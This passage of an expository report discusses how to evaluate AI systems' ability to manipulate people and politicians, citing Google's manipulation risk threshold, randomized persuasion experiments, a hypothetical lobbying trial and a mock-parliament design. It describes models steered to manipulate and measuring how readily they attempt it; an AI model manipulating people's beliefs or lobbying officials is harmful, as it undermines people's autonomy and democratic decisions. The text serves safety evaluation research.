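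Pozniak and Sania give three reasons why foreign policy is hard to test. First, nobody can list all the situations and moves, since negotiators can invent new kinds of agreement or dissolve the institution that enforces the rules. Second, the truth is often hidden. A government may conceal what it would accept, and after a deal nobody can observe what a tougher negotiator would have obtained. Third, people disagree about what counts as success. An agreement can bring peace at the border but make the government lose the next election, and choosing how to weigh the two is itself a political decision. All three reasons also apply to coalition talks and leadership contests.

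Google made manipulation a formal risk category in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025) and kept it in the version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* dated 17 April 2026. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, making severe harm more likely. Google still calls the threshold exploratory and the research behind it "nascent". It recommends only moderate protection against theft of such a model, partly because it expects the harm to develop slowly enough for society to defend itself.

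The framework has no risk category or threshold for forecasting. But when Google updates a model, it uses general benchmark scores, among other things, to decide whether the new version needs another full risk assessment. This is a sensible use of general ability as a proxy, because a high score leads to a direct test instead of replacing one.

Google DeepMind (2026) describes a design for testing influence directly on people. Researchers record participants' attitudes, then randomly assign them to a comparison group without AI, a model under explicit steering, or a model under less explicit steering. Afterwards they measure attitudes and behaviour and debrief everyone. They assess how well manipulation works and how readily the model attempts it, neither of which a forecasting score could measure.

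### Testing influence on people

Experiments on opinions are fairly easy to justify. Participants agree to take part, a conversation lasts minutes, and the researchers can correct false claims at the end. Yale's human subjects committee ruled Chen and colleagues' study exempt from full review, although the chatbots in the study's second experiment argued against each participant's own view.

Consent is harder to obtain when an experiment could change a political decision. If researchers let an AI system lobby members of parliament on a real bill, the members might agree to take part, but the people subject to the law would not have been asked. Debriefing participants afterward would not reverse the vote. The researchers would also have to build and refine a system that is good at influencing politicians, and someone else might then use it.

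Such an experiment might not even give a clear answer. Suppose a parliament has 100 members, half of whom would support a bill anyway, and the system lobbies a randomly chosen 50. The difference in support between the two groups would have a standard error of about ten percentage points, so even an effect of 20 points would be barely distinguishable from chance. Members the system never contacted would also hear its arguments from colleagues, which would make its effect look smaller than it was.

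Pozniak and Sania recommend dividing foreign policy work into bounded tasks instead of asking whether a model is good at foreign policy. A model could map the interests of the parties to a dispute, detect signs that a crisis is worsening, suggest options, find ambiguous clauses in a draft treaty, or check whether the parties are following an agreement. Experts can judge most of these outputs without waiting years for the consequences. But the tasks test how useful a model is to a diplomat, and only some of them, such as mapping interests, are clearly relevant to gaining influence.

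Researchers could test influence in a mock parliament where former politicians and officials work on an invented bill. They would give each participant private goals and pay them according to how well the final law met those goals. They would randomly assign some parties an AI adviser, others a human adviser and the rest none, then compare the resulting laws. Former politicians and officials know how to resist pressure and when to distrust an offer, so they would be harder to influence than paid survey participants. However, they would have no career or voters to lose, and the researchers would have given the AI system access to them.

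Publishing a detailed account of which tactics worked on experienced politicians would help anyone who wanted to manipulate them. Pozniak and Sania suggest restricting sensitive tests to expert panels or secure facilities. Researchers could publish how large the effects were and keep the most effective messages private.
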